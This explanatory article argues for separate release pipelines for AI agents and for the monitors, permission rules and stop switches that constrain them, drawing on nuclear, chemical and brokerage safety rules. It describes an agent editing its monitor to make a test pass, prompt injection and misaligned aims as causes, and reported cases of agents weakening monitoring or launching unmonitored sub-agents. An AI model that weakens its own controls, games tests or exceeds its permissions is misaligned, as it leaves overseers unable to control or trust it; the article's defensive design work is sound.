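# Separate release pipelines for AI agents and for the safety controls that constrain them

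## The two pipelines, and what goes wrong when an agent can use both

Companies where AI agents write and ship code can use two separate release pipelines. One delivers the agent's changes to users, and the other, which has its own reviewers and credentials, delivers changes to the safety controls that limit, watch or stop the agent. Nuclear plants, chemical plants and stock brokers kept protection separate from ordinary operation long before AI agents existed. Software companies have a newer reason to do so, because an agent that can edit a company's code may also be able to edit the code that restrains it.

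### How a change reaches production

Most companies keep their source code in a repository, a shared store of files that records who changed each one and when. Suppose an engineer wants to correct the way a web service prints dates. She edits her own copy of the file and records the edit as a commit, a labelled entry in the history. The commit affects nobody else until it is merged into the main version, so she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits that shows colleagues each line she added or removed. In the review, one of them reads the proposal and either approves it or asks for changes. Meanwhile, automated tests run the altered code on cases with known answers, and a failed test normally blocks the merge.

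After the merge, a build system turns the source files into an artefact, the package or configuration file that will run. Deployment copies the artefact to the production machines, which serve real users, and starts it there. The sequence from commit to running software is called a pipeline.

At many companies, no person is involved after the merge. The deployment system holds a credential, such as a cryptographic key, that authorizes it to replace the software on the production machines. Anyone who can get a change merged can therefore use that credential without holding it. This is convenient for the engineer with the date fix, but it becomes a problem when an agent can get changes merged.

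### Agents, harnesses and controls

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a cloud service. The model by itself only produces output. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results, prompts the model for the next step and holds the credentials the tools need.

A control is any component that limits, watches, records or stops an agent. The common kinds are easiest to tell apart by example:

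- A permission rule sets out what the agent may use. One line in a configuration file might let it read the customer database but not write to it.
- A sandbox confines the agent's commands to an isolated environment, for instance a virtual machine with no internet connection.
- A monitor examines the agent's actions, and sometimes its reasoning, for signs of trouble. It might flag a command that copies passwords to an outside address.
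- An approval gate holds an action until a person agrees to it. The agent asks to delete a database, and nothing happens until the engineer on duty confirms.
- A log records what the agent did, such as every command it ran and the time.
- A stop switch ends the agent's work, typically by closing its sessions and revoking its credentials.

Monitors in use differ mainly in when they act. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitor checked every action before it was executed. The system analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a documentation page for outside developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions without making the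 agent wait for a verdict. It can stop the conversation when it finds a possible problem. For its own coding agents, OpenAI has used a slower system that reviews sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

All of these controls consist at least partly of software and configuration, which somebody has to build and deploy from source files. So every control already has a pipeline, even if nobody at the company has thought about which one it should use.

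### One change, followed twice

A company might use a coding agent to maintain the service that the agent itself runs on. Engineers give the agent tasks, and it edits the code and opens pull requests. In this example, one repository holds the service (including the harness), the agent's permission file, and a monitor that checks each tool call before the harness carries it out. One pipeline ships all of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a close real-life parallel. Fortune (2026) reported in January that it wrote about 90% of its own code.

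An engineer asks the agent to speed up the service by letting a single tool call carry several commands. The agent replaces the `command` field in each tool call, which holds one command, with a `commands` field, which holds a list. The monitor still looks for the old field and blocks any call it cannot read, so it blocks every step of an automated test that runs a sample task from start to finish, and the test fails. The agent makes the test pass, as a hurried programmer might, by changing four lines of the monitor so that calls without the old field go through unchecked.

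With a single pipeline, the same pull request changes thirty files of the service and four lines of the monitor. Its description includes an accurate note that the monitor has been updated to the new format. The reviewer, who works on the service and knows it well, confirms that the batches of commands run in the right order and approves the request. The build system produces new artefacts for both the service and the monitor, and the deployment system installs them. The monitor then appears to be running normally but checks nothing.

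It could be a while before anybody noticed. If the agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and a healthy monitor would block them at the rate Anthropic reported, the company should expect one block every three weeks or so. A fortnight of silence would look perfectly ordinary. (The rate at another company could of course be very different.)

The company now has two pipelines. The agent pipeline ships the agent's changes to the service. The control pipeline ships the monitor and the permission file, and it has its own approvers and its own deployment credential, which neither the agent nor its harness can use. The monitor and the permission file are the first items in the protected set, which is everything that may change only through the control pipeline. A real company's set would include more. These files can stay in the same repository as the service's code, as long as they have different rules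 for merging and release.

The agent makes the same edits, but this time its pull request is blocked at the merge, because a service reviewer's approval is not enough to change a protected file under the repository's rules. If somebody has set that rule up wrongly and the four lines are merged anyway, they still do not reach production with the service, because the agent pipeline's credential cannot replace the monitor on the production machines. They wait for the next monitor release, where the control pipeline's approvers must approve them first.

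The agent can now either keep the old field in the service alongside the new one or propose its four-line change to the monitor's maintainers. An approver there sees the change without the thirty files around it and must decide whether the monitor still checks everything it did before. It clearly does not, so she asks for a version that reads the list, and the speed-up waits until that version is released.

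The example depends on the old monitor blocking calls it could not read. If it had let them through, the agent would not have needed to change the monitor, because the service's format change, which the agent pipeline can legitimately ship, would have been enough to let calls pass unchecked. Separate pipelines protect a monitor's code but not the data the service sends it, so a company has to protect that data by other means.

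### The argument in premises

The case for separation is short enough to set out in full:

1. A control binds an agent only if the agent cannot change the control alone.
2. Whoever can write and release a component can change it.
3. Therefore, if an agent can write and release its own controls, those controls do not bind it, and only its own good behaviour does.

Here, a control "binds" an agent only if the agent cannot change it. A permission file that the agent could rewrite is still worth having, because it stops the agent from deleting the wrong database as long as the agent leaves the file alone. But the file can't be relied on if the agent edits it, for whatever reason.

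Few people would dispute the second premise. The disagreement is over the word "alone". In the single pipeline above, a human reviewer approved the agent's change, so strictly speaking the agent did not release it alone. If a reviewer reliably caught every change to a control, a shared pipeline would satisfy the first premise, so the dispute is about how reliable such reviewers are. The reviewer in the example was honest and competent, but he approved the change while looking at something else. When the approval comes from a second copy of the same model, or when small changes merge automatically once the tests pass, it is fair to say the agent released the change alone, even if the pull request lists two names.

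Separate pipelines are necessary for a control to constrain an agent, unless review within a shared pipeline does the same job, but they are not sufficient. An agent that cannot change a control may still get round it, for example by using a tool that the control does not cover.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent's motive. In the example, the agent made an honest mistake while trying to get the test to pass. But an outsider could have caused the same four lines to be written through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent takes for an instruction in the bug reports, web pages or other people's code that it reads. A bug report that recommends skipping unreadable calls would be enough. The agent might also have misaligned aims, meaning that it is pursuing something its developers did not intend, in which case an idle monitor would be useful to it. The edit is the same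 in all of these cases, and the approver in the control pipeline can reject it without knowing which case it is.

This is an advantage because the cause can be hard to establish even afterwards. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal agents had weakened monitoring during routine coding work, and the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

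The causes differ in how much the separation has to withstand. An agent that made an honest mistake will probably go back and fix the service once the merge fails. An attacker, or an agent intent on reducing its oversight, may try again with a more innocent-looking change or look for the control pipeline's credential. A merge rule that is strong enough against accidents could be far too weak against these attempts, so a company needs some idea of which threat it is building against before it can say how strict the control pipeline has to be.

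### How much code agents now write

At the largest AI developers, agents now write much of the software, so even careful reviewers may miss an edit to a control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no human typed either. Anthropic's leadership has publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

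Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next ‘26* that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share had been 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both sell the tools that generate the code. Their percentages also measure different things, so the gap between 75% and 80% means very little. Google's figure counts all AI-generated code, which can include suggestions an engineer accepted line by line as well as work an agent did by itself.

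Pichai adds that engineers approve the AI-generated code, so at Google a person must still approve an agent's code before it is merged. How much protection that gives depends on how closely the person can read it. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but a reviewer's workload depends on the number of lines. If the hours available for review had stayed the same, reviewers would have an eighth as much time for each line. The company says that human review has become a bottleneck.

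Part of its response is an automated Claude reviewer, which now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat service. That is a substantial gain, since those bugs had all got past the company's engineers, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. The test also concerned product bugs, which eventually cause incidents. A monitor that has stopped checking without anyone noticing may cause no incident for months, and there is no obvious reason to expect a general-purpose reviewer to catch such failures more often.

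A control pipeline separates changes that touch controls from the rest of the agent-written code and sends them to reviewers who have little else to read. It does not reduce the total volume of agent-written code. Whether the reviewers can keep up depends on how many of these changes there are, and the percentages from Anthropic and Google do not show how much agent-written code belongs to controls such as permission files and monitors.

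## Why nuclear plants, chemical plants and stock brokers keep protection separate

Engineers and regulators in several older fields have had to decide how much the equipment that runs a dangerous process may share with the equipment that stops it. Most of their rules allow some sharing under certain conditions, and those conditions are more useful to a software company than the general principle of separation. The term "control system" can be confusing here, because in a power station or chemical plant it means the ordinary equipment that keeps the process running. A "protection" or "safety" system restrains the process. The plant's control system therefore corresponds to an AI agent and its harness, and the protection system to the agent's monitors, permission rules and stop switches.

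### Nuclear reactors

A reactor's control system adjusts its power during normal operation, for instance by moving control rods in and out of the core. The protection system measures quantities such as pressure and temperature and shuts the reactor down when they leave a safe range. Criterion 24 of the US *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires designers to separate the two systems, but allows them to share a part, such as a sensor, if the protection system would still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence after that part failed. One of those requirements, from Criterion 21, is that no single failure may disable the protection.

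Under Criterion 24, a protection system that shares a sensor with the control system may need an extra sensor. Suppose the protection system has three pressure sensors and shuts the reactor down when any two read high, so it still works if one fails. Now suppose the control system also uses one of the three to regulate the pressure. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure. The same fault has then created the danger and disabled one of the sensors that should detect it. Both remaining sensors must work, so one more failure would prevent the shutdown, and the design doesn't meet Criterion 24. Adding a fourth sensor solves the problem.

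Criterion 23 says that when the protection system fails, for example because it loses power or somebody disconnects it, it must go into a safe state or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable. Software engineers call going into the safe state "failing closed", meaning that the overseen system stops when its safeguard breaks.

The criteria are less complete on failures with a shared cause. As of August 2026, their introduction still listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems among the matters the regulator had yet to settle. An edit that disables several safeguards at once would be a failure of this kind, and adding a fourth sensor would not help if the edit disabled all four.

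The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also adjusts its requirements to the level of risk. Its separate guidance for facilities that do not generate power, such as research reactors, starts from the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the reactor's protection from other subsystems. A company whose agent can edit only a test website might reasonably decide that it doesn't need separation either.

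### Chemical plants

Chemical plants and similar sites follow IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the standard, the basic process control system runs the plant and the safety instrumented system protects it. Under Part 1 of the standard (IEC, 2003), the plant's owner can either build the control system to the same demanding requirements as the safety system or keep the two separate enough that the control system cannot compromise safety.

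The rule is stricter if the safety system also does ordinary work. Any hardware or software that could harm a safety function then counts as part of the safety system and must meet its requirements. By this logic, a company that ships its service and its monitor through one pipeline should review every change to the service as strictly as a change to the monitor. Few companies could do that, which is a practical argument for separate pipelines.

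A note to the same clause defines adequate independence to mean that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to the ordinary software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The condition on programming access applies closely to agents that write code. The single-pipeline company described earlier would not meet it, because the agent's programming access to the service was enough to disable the monitor.

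The standard also limits how much an owner may rely on the process controller for protection. Unless the controller meets the standard's requirements, the owner must assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than ten. IEC reminds designers that part of the controller may start the accident. An agent's good behaviour deserves similar treatment because, although it probably prevents a lot of harm, the agent might also cause that harm.

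In its guidance on applying the standard, IEC (2003) describes a tank whose process controller and safety system share a level sensor. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to fill the tank, and the safety system cannot detect that the level is too high. The IEC concludes that a shared sensor is difficult to justify even at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels.

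IEC has since replaced the 2003 edition, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is the European version of the newer text. The reasons for separation have changed little. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), a guide for plant owners, gives five. Separation reduces failures with a common cause, leaves engineers free to change the process controller, makes the safety system easier to validate, keeps revisions to the controller from affecting the safety system, and reduces the analysis needed. Separation can take extra time, but it can also save time, because engineers generally change the process controller far more often than the safety system, and if the two were one system, each of those changes would need safety approval.

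Plants differ in how fully they separate the two systems. In an air-gapped plant, each system has its own network, its own engineering workstation (the computer from which engineers load new programs) and often its own supplier. In an integrated plant, the systems have separate processors but share a network and sometimes a workstation. A few plants run both on one processor. By 2017 the Association was describing air-gapping as a legacy concept and integrated systems as increasingly common.

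The closest equivalent to a release pipeline in a chemical plant is the engineering workstation. According to the Association, a workstation shared by the control and safety systems would normally have access protection to prevent inadvertent changes to the safety system. Like the merge rule in the earlier example, protection meant to prevent accidents may be too weak against an attacker, and the Association says the risk of cyber attack grows with integration. It also warns that one person or team may end up engineering and maintaining both systems, and it prefers separate design teams, documents and test procedures.

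### Stock brokers

A stock exchange takes orders only from its members, which are mostly brokers. A broker can let a customer, such as a hedge fund, send orders electronically under the broker's own identifier. Before 2010, some brokers did this without checking the orders at all. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* gives an example of what could go wrong. If a faulty program placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

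SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to run automatic checks before each order reaches the exchange. These include financial checks, which reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes, and regulatory checks, which for example block trades the customer is not allowed to make. Both must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran the checks "would be policing itself".

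A broker can have "exclusive" control of the checks without writing the software. It may buy the checks from another company and let an outside company do routine maintenance and upgrades. That company must be independent of the customer, and the broker must examine the changes. Only the broker's own staff may adjust the checks, for instance by raising a customer's credit limit during the day. The SEC cares more about keeping customers away from the settings that restrain them than about who wrote the code. If an AI developer followed the same rule, an agent could draft a change to its own monitor but not release it, although a strict reading might rule out even the draft.

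The rule has one exception. A broker may delegate specific regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer knows the end client better and can therefore apply the checks more effectively. The two must sign a contract after a thorough investigation. The first broker remains fully responsible and must keep the financial checks itself. SEC staff later added that the customer must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. The exception therefore doesn't let a firm check its own trades.

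Some firms have lost exclusive control by relying on a supplier. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary by the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that let a trading venue set their financial thresholds without their input. A company that installs a vendor's agent monitor and never checks its default settings could be in much the same position.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

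The nuclear, chemical and brokerage rules specify what a safeguard must be independent of. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses how a plant could safely run software that nobody fully trusts. Factories were keeping outdated software because a faulty new version could halt production. The usual protection was to run copies on several computers and follow the majority, but this led to what the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

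Their answer, the Simplex architecture, combines a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller runs the plant, but if the plant is about to leave its safe limits, the simple controller takes over. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a computer keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it was running and to insert any bugs they liked. They reported that these changes could improve the pendulum's performance but not degrade it.

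*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a fast one is. They let the fast program reorder the list, but not add, delete or alter items, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, whoever wrote the fast program. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler backup can handle. The backup's design comes from the older Boeing 747.

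Sha lists the conditions that engineers must verify before relying on this. The most relevant here is that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that switches between them. A control pipeline helps meet this condition.

The 1995 paper also makes the bolder claim that a version with three computers can tolerate attacks by someone with full administrator access, as long as the attacker is confined to one of the three. An agent pipeline that installs the same change on every machine would break that assumption with a single release.

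### The reference monitor and the second key

Computer security had to deal with hostile users earlier than most of engineering. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, proposed that a single mechanism should decide every request by a program to use data or equipment. He called the idea a reference monitor. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

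- It is always invoked, so no request can reach the data by another route.
- It is tamperproof, so the programs it restrains cannot change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Separate pipelines contribute mainly to the second condition. They do nothing for the first if some of the agent's tools bypass the monitor. The third is hard for AI developers to meet because many agent monitors are themselves AI models, and nobody can test a large model completely. The components around the monitor can be much smaller. For example, a rule that rejects any pull request touching a protected file may take a few lines, which people can check thoroughly even if they cannot check the monitor that the rule protects.

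Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected design principles for secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one if different people or programs hold the keys, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. For an agent, the accident would be an honest mistake, the deception would be a prompt injection, and the breach of trust would be misaligned aims. Two-party review applies the same principle to code by requiring two trusted people for each change. It gives no protection if one party holds both keys, as an agent would if it could also use its reviewer's account.

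### What a shared cause does to the odds

A rough calculation illustrates the value of separation. Suppose a company has two layers of protection, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that 10% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables both layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. IEC's guidance lists examples such as corrosion, power supplies, software errors and human errors. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The other 90% of failures are still independent and coincide with probability (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.000081. Both layers therefore fail together with a probability of about 0.00108, or roughly one time in 925. That is about eleven times as often as before, even though neither layer has become less reliable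 by itself.

In general, if each layer fails with probability *p* and a fraction *c* of its failures are shared, both fail with probability of about *cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)². With *p* at 0.01, the result depends heavily on *c*:

| Shared fraction of failures | Both layers fail | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | the same |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | 2 times worse |
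| 10% | about 1 in 925 | 11 times worse |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 | 50 times worse |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 100 times worse |

At a shared fraction of 10%, the common cause accounts for more than nine tenths of the risk. A third layer exposed to the same cause would reduce the total only from 0.00108 to about 0.00100. The company would reduce the risk much more by removing the common cause.

Shared write access is a common cause of this kind, and it pushes the shared fraction towards one for failures that result from an edit. Suppose the agent can change both layers, a permission file and a monitor. Disk faults and ordinary bugs may still affect them separately. But if somebody plants instructions that lead the agent to loosen the permission file, those instructions can also lead it to switch off the monitor in the same commit. An honest agent might also alter both, for instance because it has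 just changed a format they depend on. The company thinks the chance of both layers failing is one in 10,000, but for failures caused by edits it is closer to one in 100. Moving just the monitor into the protected set would remove this common cause, because an edit by the agent could then disable only the permission file.

Other common causes of failure remain after the company has separated write access. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether having different authors is enough to make failures independent. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 of the tests at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as often as independent failures would predict. Programmers who had not worked together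 had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

Most of the failures in the experiment affected only one version, so it does not show that using different authors is useless. But a company should not multiply two safeguards' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail merely because different people wrote them. If the same AI model wrote both the service and its monitor, their failures may well overlap more than those of the students' programs did.

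IEC's guidance makes a related distinction between identical and diverse separation. Two separate devices of the same type protect against random breakdowns, and devices of different types also reduce the chance that both have the same design fault. Diversity also has a drawback, because technicians make more maintenance mistakes with unfamiliar equipment. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, points out that splitting a budget among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. Sha considers a simple, reliable core more important than the degree of diversity. This is a reason for an AI company to spend first on a small control that it can check thoroughly, rather than on a second complicated monitor.

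### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

Most of the engineering rules deal with random faults and human error, not deliberate attempts to get round the safety system. An agent may be able to read the monitor's source code and find a type of command that the monitor never checks. The monitor would then fail every time the agent used that type of command, even if it had failed only once in 100 times in the past. The figures in the table therefore do not apply to an agent that tries to avoid its controls, although a common cause of failure would still do damage.

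A good track record is also weaker evidence for an AI monitor than for an aircraft backup. The design behind the Boeing 777's backup had over 25 years of service, and the laws of flight did not change during that time. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a monitor that worked well on the last agent may miss some of the next agent's actions, even if nobody has edited the monitor.

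Simplex is even harder to apply to AI agents, because it needs a test for whether the system is about to leave its safe limits. Engineers can calculate this for a pendulum, but no comparable test exists for whether a change to a large codebase is safe, so a simple controller would have no way to detect when to take over. The method works well for narrower questions, such as whether a pull request touches a protected file, which is as easy to check as whether a list is in order.

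Rule 15c3-5 and the reference monitor are closer to the case of AI agents because they allow for a party that may want the safeguard to fail. A hedge fund can profit from a higher credit limit, and Anderson had to consider programs written by an attacker. Both solutions put the safeguard out of reach of the party it restrains. IEC's note on programming access has the same effect, though its field is mostly concerned with accidents. None of these rules depends on estimating how often the safeguard will fail or judging anyone's motives, so they apply to an agent with little change.

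IEC's rule that anything able to harm a safety function counts as part of it also applies to AI agents, but software companies will find it harder to apply than chemical plants do. A plant engineer can trace the wires from a sensor to a valve and see what the safety system depends on. A monitor for an agent may depend on a build server, a credential store and dozens of software libraries, and the agent may have permission to edit several of them.

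## Deciding what must be protected from the agent's changes

The company in the opening example put two files in its protected set, the monitor and the permission file. The agent can then no longer rewrite the monitor. But several other things also affect what the monitor does, and the agent may be able to change those instead:

- The settings might list which tools the monitor checks. If somebody removes the command line from the list, the monitor ignores every command.
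- An on/off flag might disable the monitor during maintenance, and it can stay off afterwards.
- The tests decide which new versions of the monitor are fit for release. Without the test for unreadable calls, a version that lets them through would pass.
- The build instructions name the source files that go into the artefact. They could name an old copy.
- The list of alert recipients might send every warning to a mailbox that nobody reads.
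- The monitor needs a credential to read the agent's tool calls. If the credential loses its access, the monitor has nothing to check.
- The approver list names the people who can approve changes to the monitor. Anyone who can edit the list can add an approver.

A reviewer who compared the monitor's source code before and after any of these edits would find no difference.

### How one flag disabled a safeguard and its log

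In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that a flag had disabled one of the company's safeguards for eleven months. The safeguard was a set of classifiers that detect and block conversations with a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not work on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

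The flag, which was meant only for internal use, turned off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers flagged, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. No AI agent was involved. The fault was in a setting, and the classifiers themselves could have been sound. The log should have been a second safeguard that revealed whatever the blocking missed, but one flag controlled both, which made it a common cause of failure.

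Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5, one of its models, searched everything the users had written in those eleven months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff reviewed the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming. None showed clear signs of misuse, although a handful covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

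This is fairly reassuring, although it depends on how well Sonnet 5 picked out the worst conversations, since the staff read fewer than a hundred. Anthropic was more worried about what else it might have missed. It cited an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry. If somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a prompt that fooled them.

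A protected set might not have prevented the failure. The gap began when the classifiers launched, so there may have been no later edit for a control pipeline to stop. But drawing up the set might have exposed the gap, because anyone who asks what can turn the classifiers off should find the flag and can then check which traffic carries it.

### The procedure

A company can look for such items systematically, by starting from its controls and working outwards:

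1. List every component that enforces a limit on the agent or records what the agent does. This list is the first version of the protected set.
2. For each item in the set, find whatever could change its content, whether and how it runs, or what it reports and to whom.
3. Add those things to the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the new items, and stop when a pass adds nothing.

The items need not be files. They can also be accounts, services, or settings that somebody changes on a web page.

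Let *P*ₙ be the set after *n* passes and *D*(*P*) be everything that could directly alter a member of *P*. Each pass computes *P*ₙ₊₁ = *P*ₙ ∪ *D*(*P*ₙ), and the procedure ends when *P*ₙ₊₁ = *P*ₙ. It always ends because the company has a finite number of components and every pass except the last adds at least one. The order in which people check the items doesn't affect the result, but missing an answer in step 2 does. For example, if people overlook the flag, they won't ask who can edit the service that stores it.

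How a component starts is particularly easy to overlook. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) recounts another incident from Anthropic's report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. People found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. A company that listed its permission checks but not the instructions for launching agents would have missed the cause.

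### Running it on the coding agent

Suppose the company from the opening example also keeps a log of the agent's tool calls and has a stop switch. The harness asks the monitor about each tool call and carries it out if the monitor agrees. A thorough run of the procedure might go like this:

| Pass | What it adds to the protected set |
|---|---|
| Start | The monitor, the permission file, the log and the stop switch |
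| 1 | The monitor's settings, on/off flag, tests, build instructions and software libraries; the alert recipients; the credentials of the monitor and stop switch; the rule for merging protected files; the deployment system; the part of the harness that consults the monitor |
| 2 | The approver list behind the merge rule; the build server; the service that stores the flags; the credential store; the library authors' repositories; the rest of the harness and the service it belongs to |
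| 3 | The login system for all these accounts; the software that the build server itself runs on; every library the service uses |
| 4 | The configuration of the company's cloud account and network, and nearly everything that depends on it |
| 5 | Nothing |

The first pass adds the harness to the protected set, which looks reasonable because the monitor is useful only if the harness consults it. The second adds the whole service, because the harness runs as part of it and a change elsewhere in the service could alter how the harness behaves. But the company uses the agent to maintain that service, so protecting all of it from the agent defeats the purpose. By the fourth pass, the control pipeline ships almost everything, and the company is back to one pipeline.

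This happens because hundreds of programs at a modern software company may depend on the same login system, credential store and build server, and whoever can change those shared systems can indirectly change all of the programs. The IEC's rule on what counts as part of a safety system has the same problem.

### Cutting the set down

The company can change the infrastructure. An item does not need protection if changing it either cannot affect the control or causes the control to stop the agent.

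Pinning removes most of the outside software. The monitor's build instructions can name an exact version of each library along with its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the library's authors publish a new version, the monitor keeps using the old one until somebody edits the pin. If somebody replaces the file under the same version number, the digest no longer matches and the build fails. The company therefore has to protect the list of pins but not the repositories where other people develop the libraries. (Pins also preserve any flaws in the old version, so someone has to keep updating them.)

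Signed artefacts do the same for the storage and networks that carry the monitor to production. The control pipeline cryptographically signs each monitor it builds, and the production machines run only monitors with a valid signature. Somebody who tampers with the stored copy can prevent the monitor from starting, but cannot make the machines run an altered version. This is safe only if the system fails closed, meaning that the agent stops when the monitor is missing.

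The harness needs a bigger change. At present it holds the credentials for the agent's tools and could use them without a check by the monitor. The company can move these credentials into a gateway, a small separate program that accepts tool calls in only one fixed format and carries them out only after the monitor has checked them. The agent can then rewrite the harness freely, because the harness can't use any tools without going through the gateway. Accepting only one format would also have fixed the weakness in the opening example, where a more permissive monitor could have let the format change through.

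Each cut replaces something large with something small:

| No longer in the set | What cuts it off | What has to be in the set instead |
|---|---|---|
| The library authors' repositories | Pinned versions | The list of pins |
| The storage and network that deliver the monitor | Signed artefacts | The signing key and the check at launch |
| The harness and the rest of the service | A narrow interface | The gateway and the tool credentials |

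Some shared components are harder to remove. Signatures don't help if the agent can alter the build server, because the server would then sign a faulty monitor, so the controls probably need a small build server of their own. The login system is even harder to separate, because most companies will not want a second one for a handful of people. But anyone who can reset an approver's password can act as that approver. Companies can at least restrict who may administer the approvers' accounts and make sure the agent's credentials don't allow it.

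Inspecting a command at the gateway also doesn't always reveal its effect, which may depend on files the agent has just edited. For example, a permission rule might allow the agent to run a deployment script. If the agent edits the script, the same command will do something else.

### Authority-set integrity

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies this problem for approvals in general. A reviewer might approve a short workflow file that only runs Terraform, a tool that creates the cloud resources described in other files. Those other files determine which permissions the deployment grants. If the company's records show only that the reviewer approved the workflow, the approval will still appear valid after the permissions in the other files change.

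For a repository *R* and a task *t*, Hossen defines the authority set *A*(*R*, *t*) as every file in *R* that the run of *t* is configured to read. It includes the file the approver saw, called the entrypoint, and every file that the entrypoint leads to directly or through others. An approval record "binds" a file if it stores the file's digest, which lets a program detect any change before the task runs. The binding is sound if it covers every file in the authority set, in which case the approval has authority-set integrity. It is exact if it also covers nothing else. If a tool loads everything in a directory, the record must cover the whole directory, because otherwise somebody could add a new file undetected.

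To find out how often the difference matters, Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. For each repository he took one entrypoint and audited its authority set by hand. The sets ranged from 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. In all, 542 commits changed a file in the authority set, but only 246 of them changed the entrypoint. The other 296 (54.6%) were ordinary commits rather than attacks, yet they would have left an approval of the entrypoint in force although the run had changed.

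The figures also allow a comparison of different ways to record an approval that is meant to last:

| What the approval is tied to | Commits that require a new approval | Relevant commits missed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the command | 0 | 542 |
| The entrypoint | 246 | 296 |
| The authority set | 542 | 0 |
| The whole repository | 5,251 | 0 |

Approvals tied to the authority set must be renewed for about one commit in ten. Tying them to the whole repository is just as safe, and simpler for a single run, because the company can run exactly the version the reviewer saw. But a standing permission tied to the whole repository would be useless, because it would expire with every commit.

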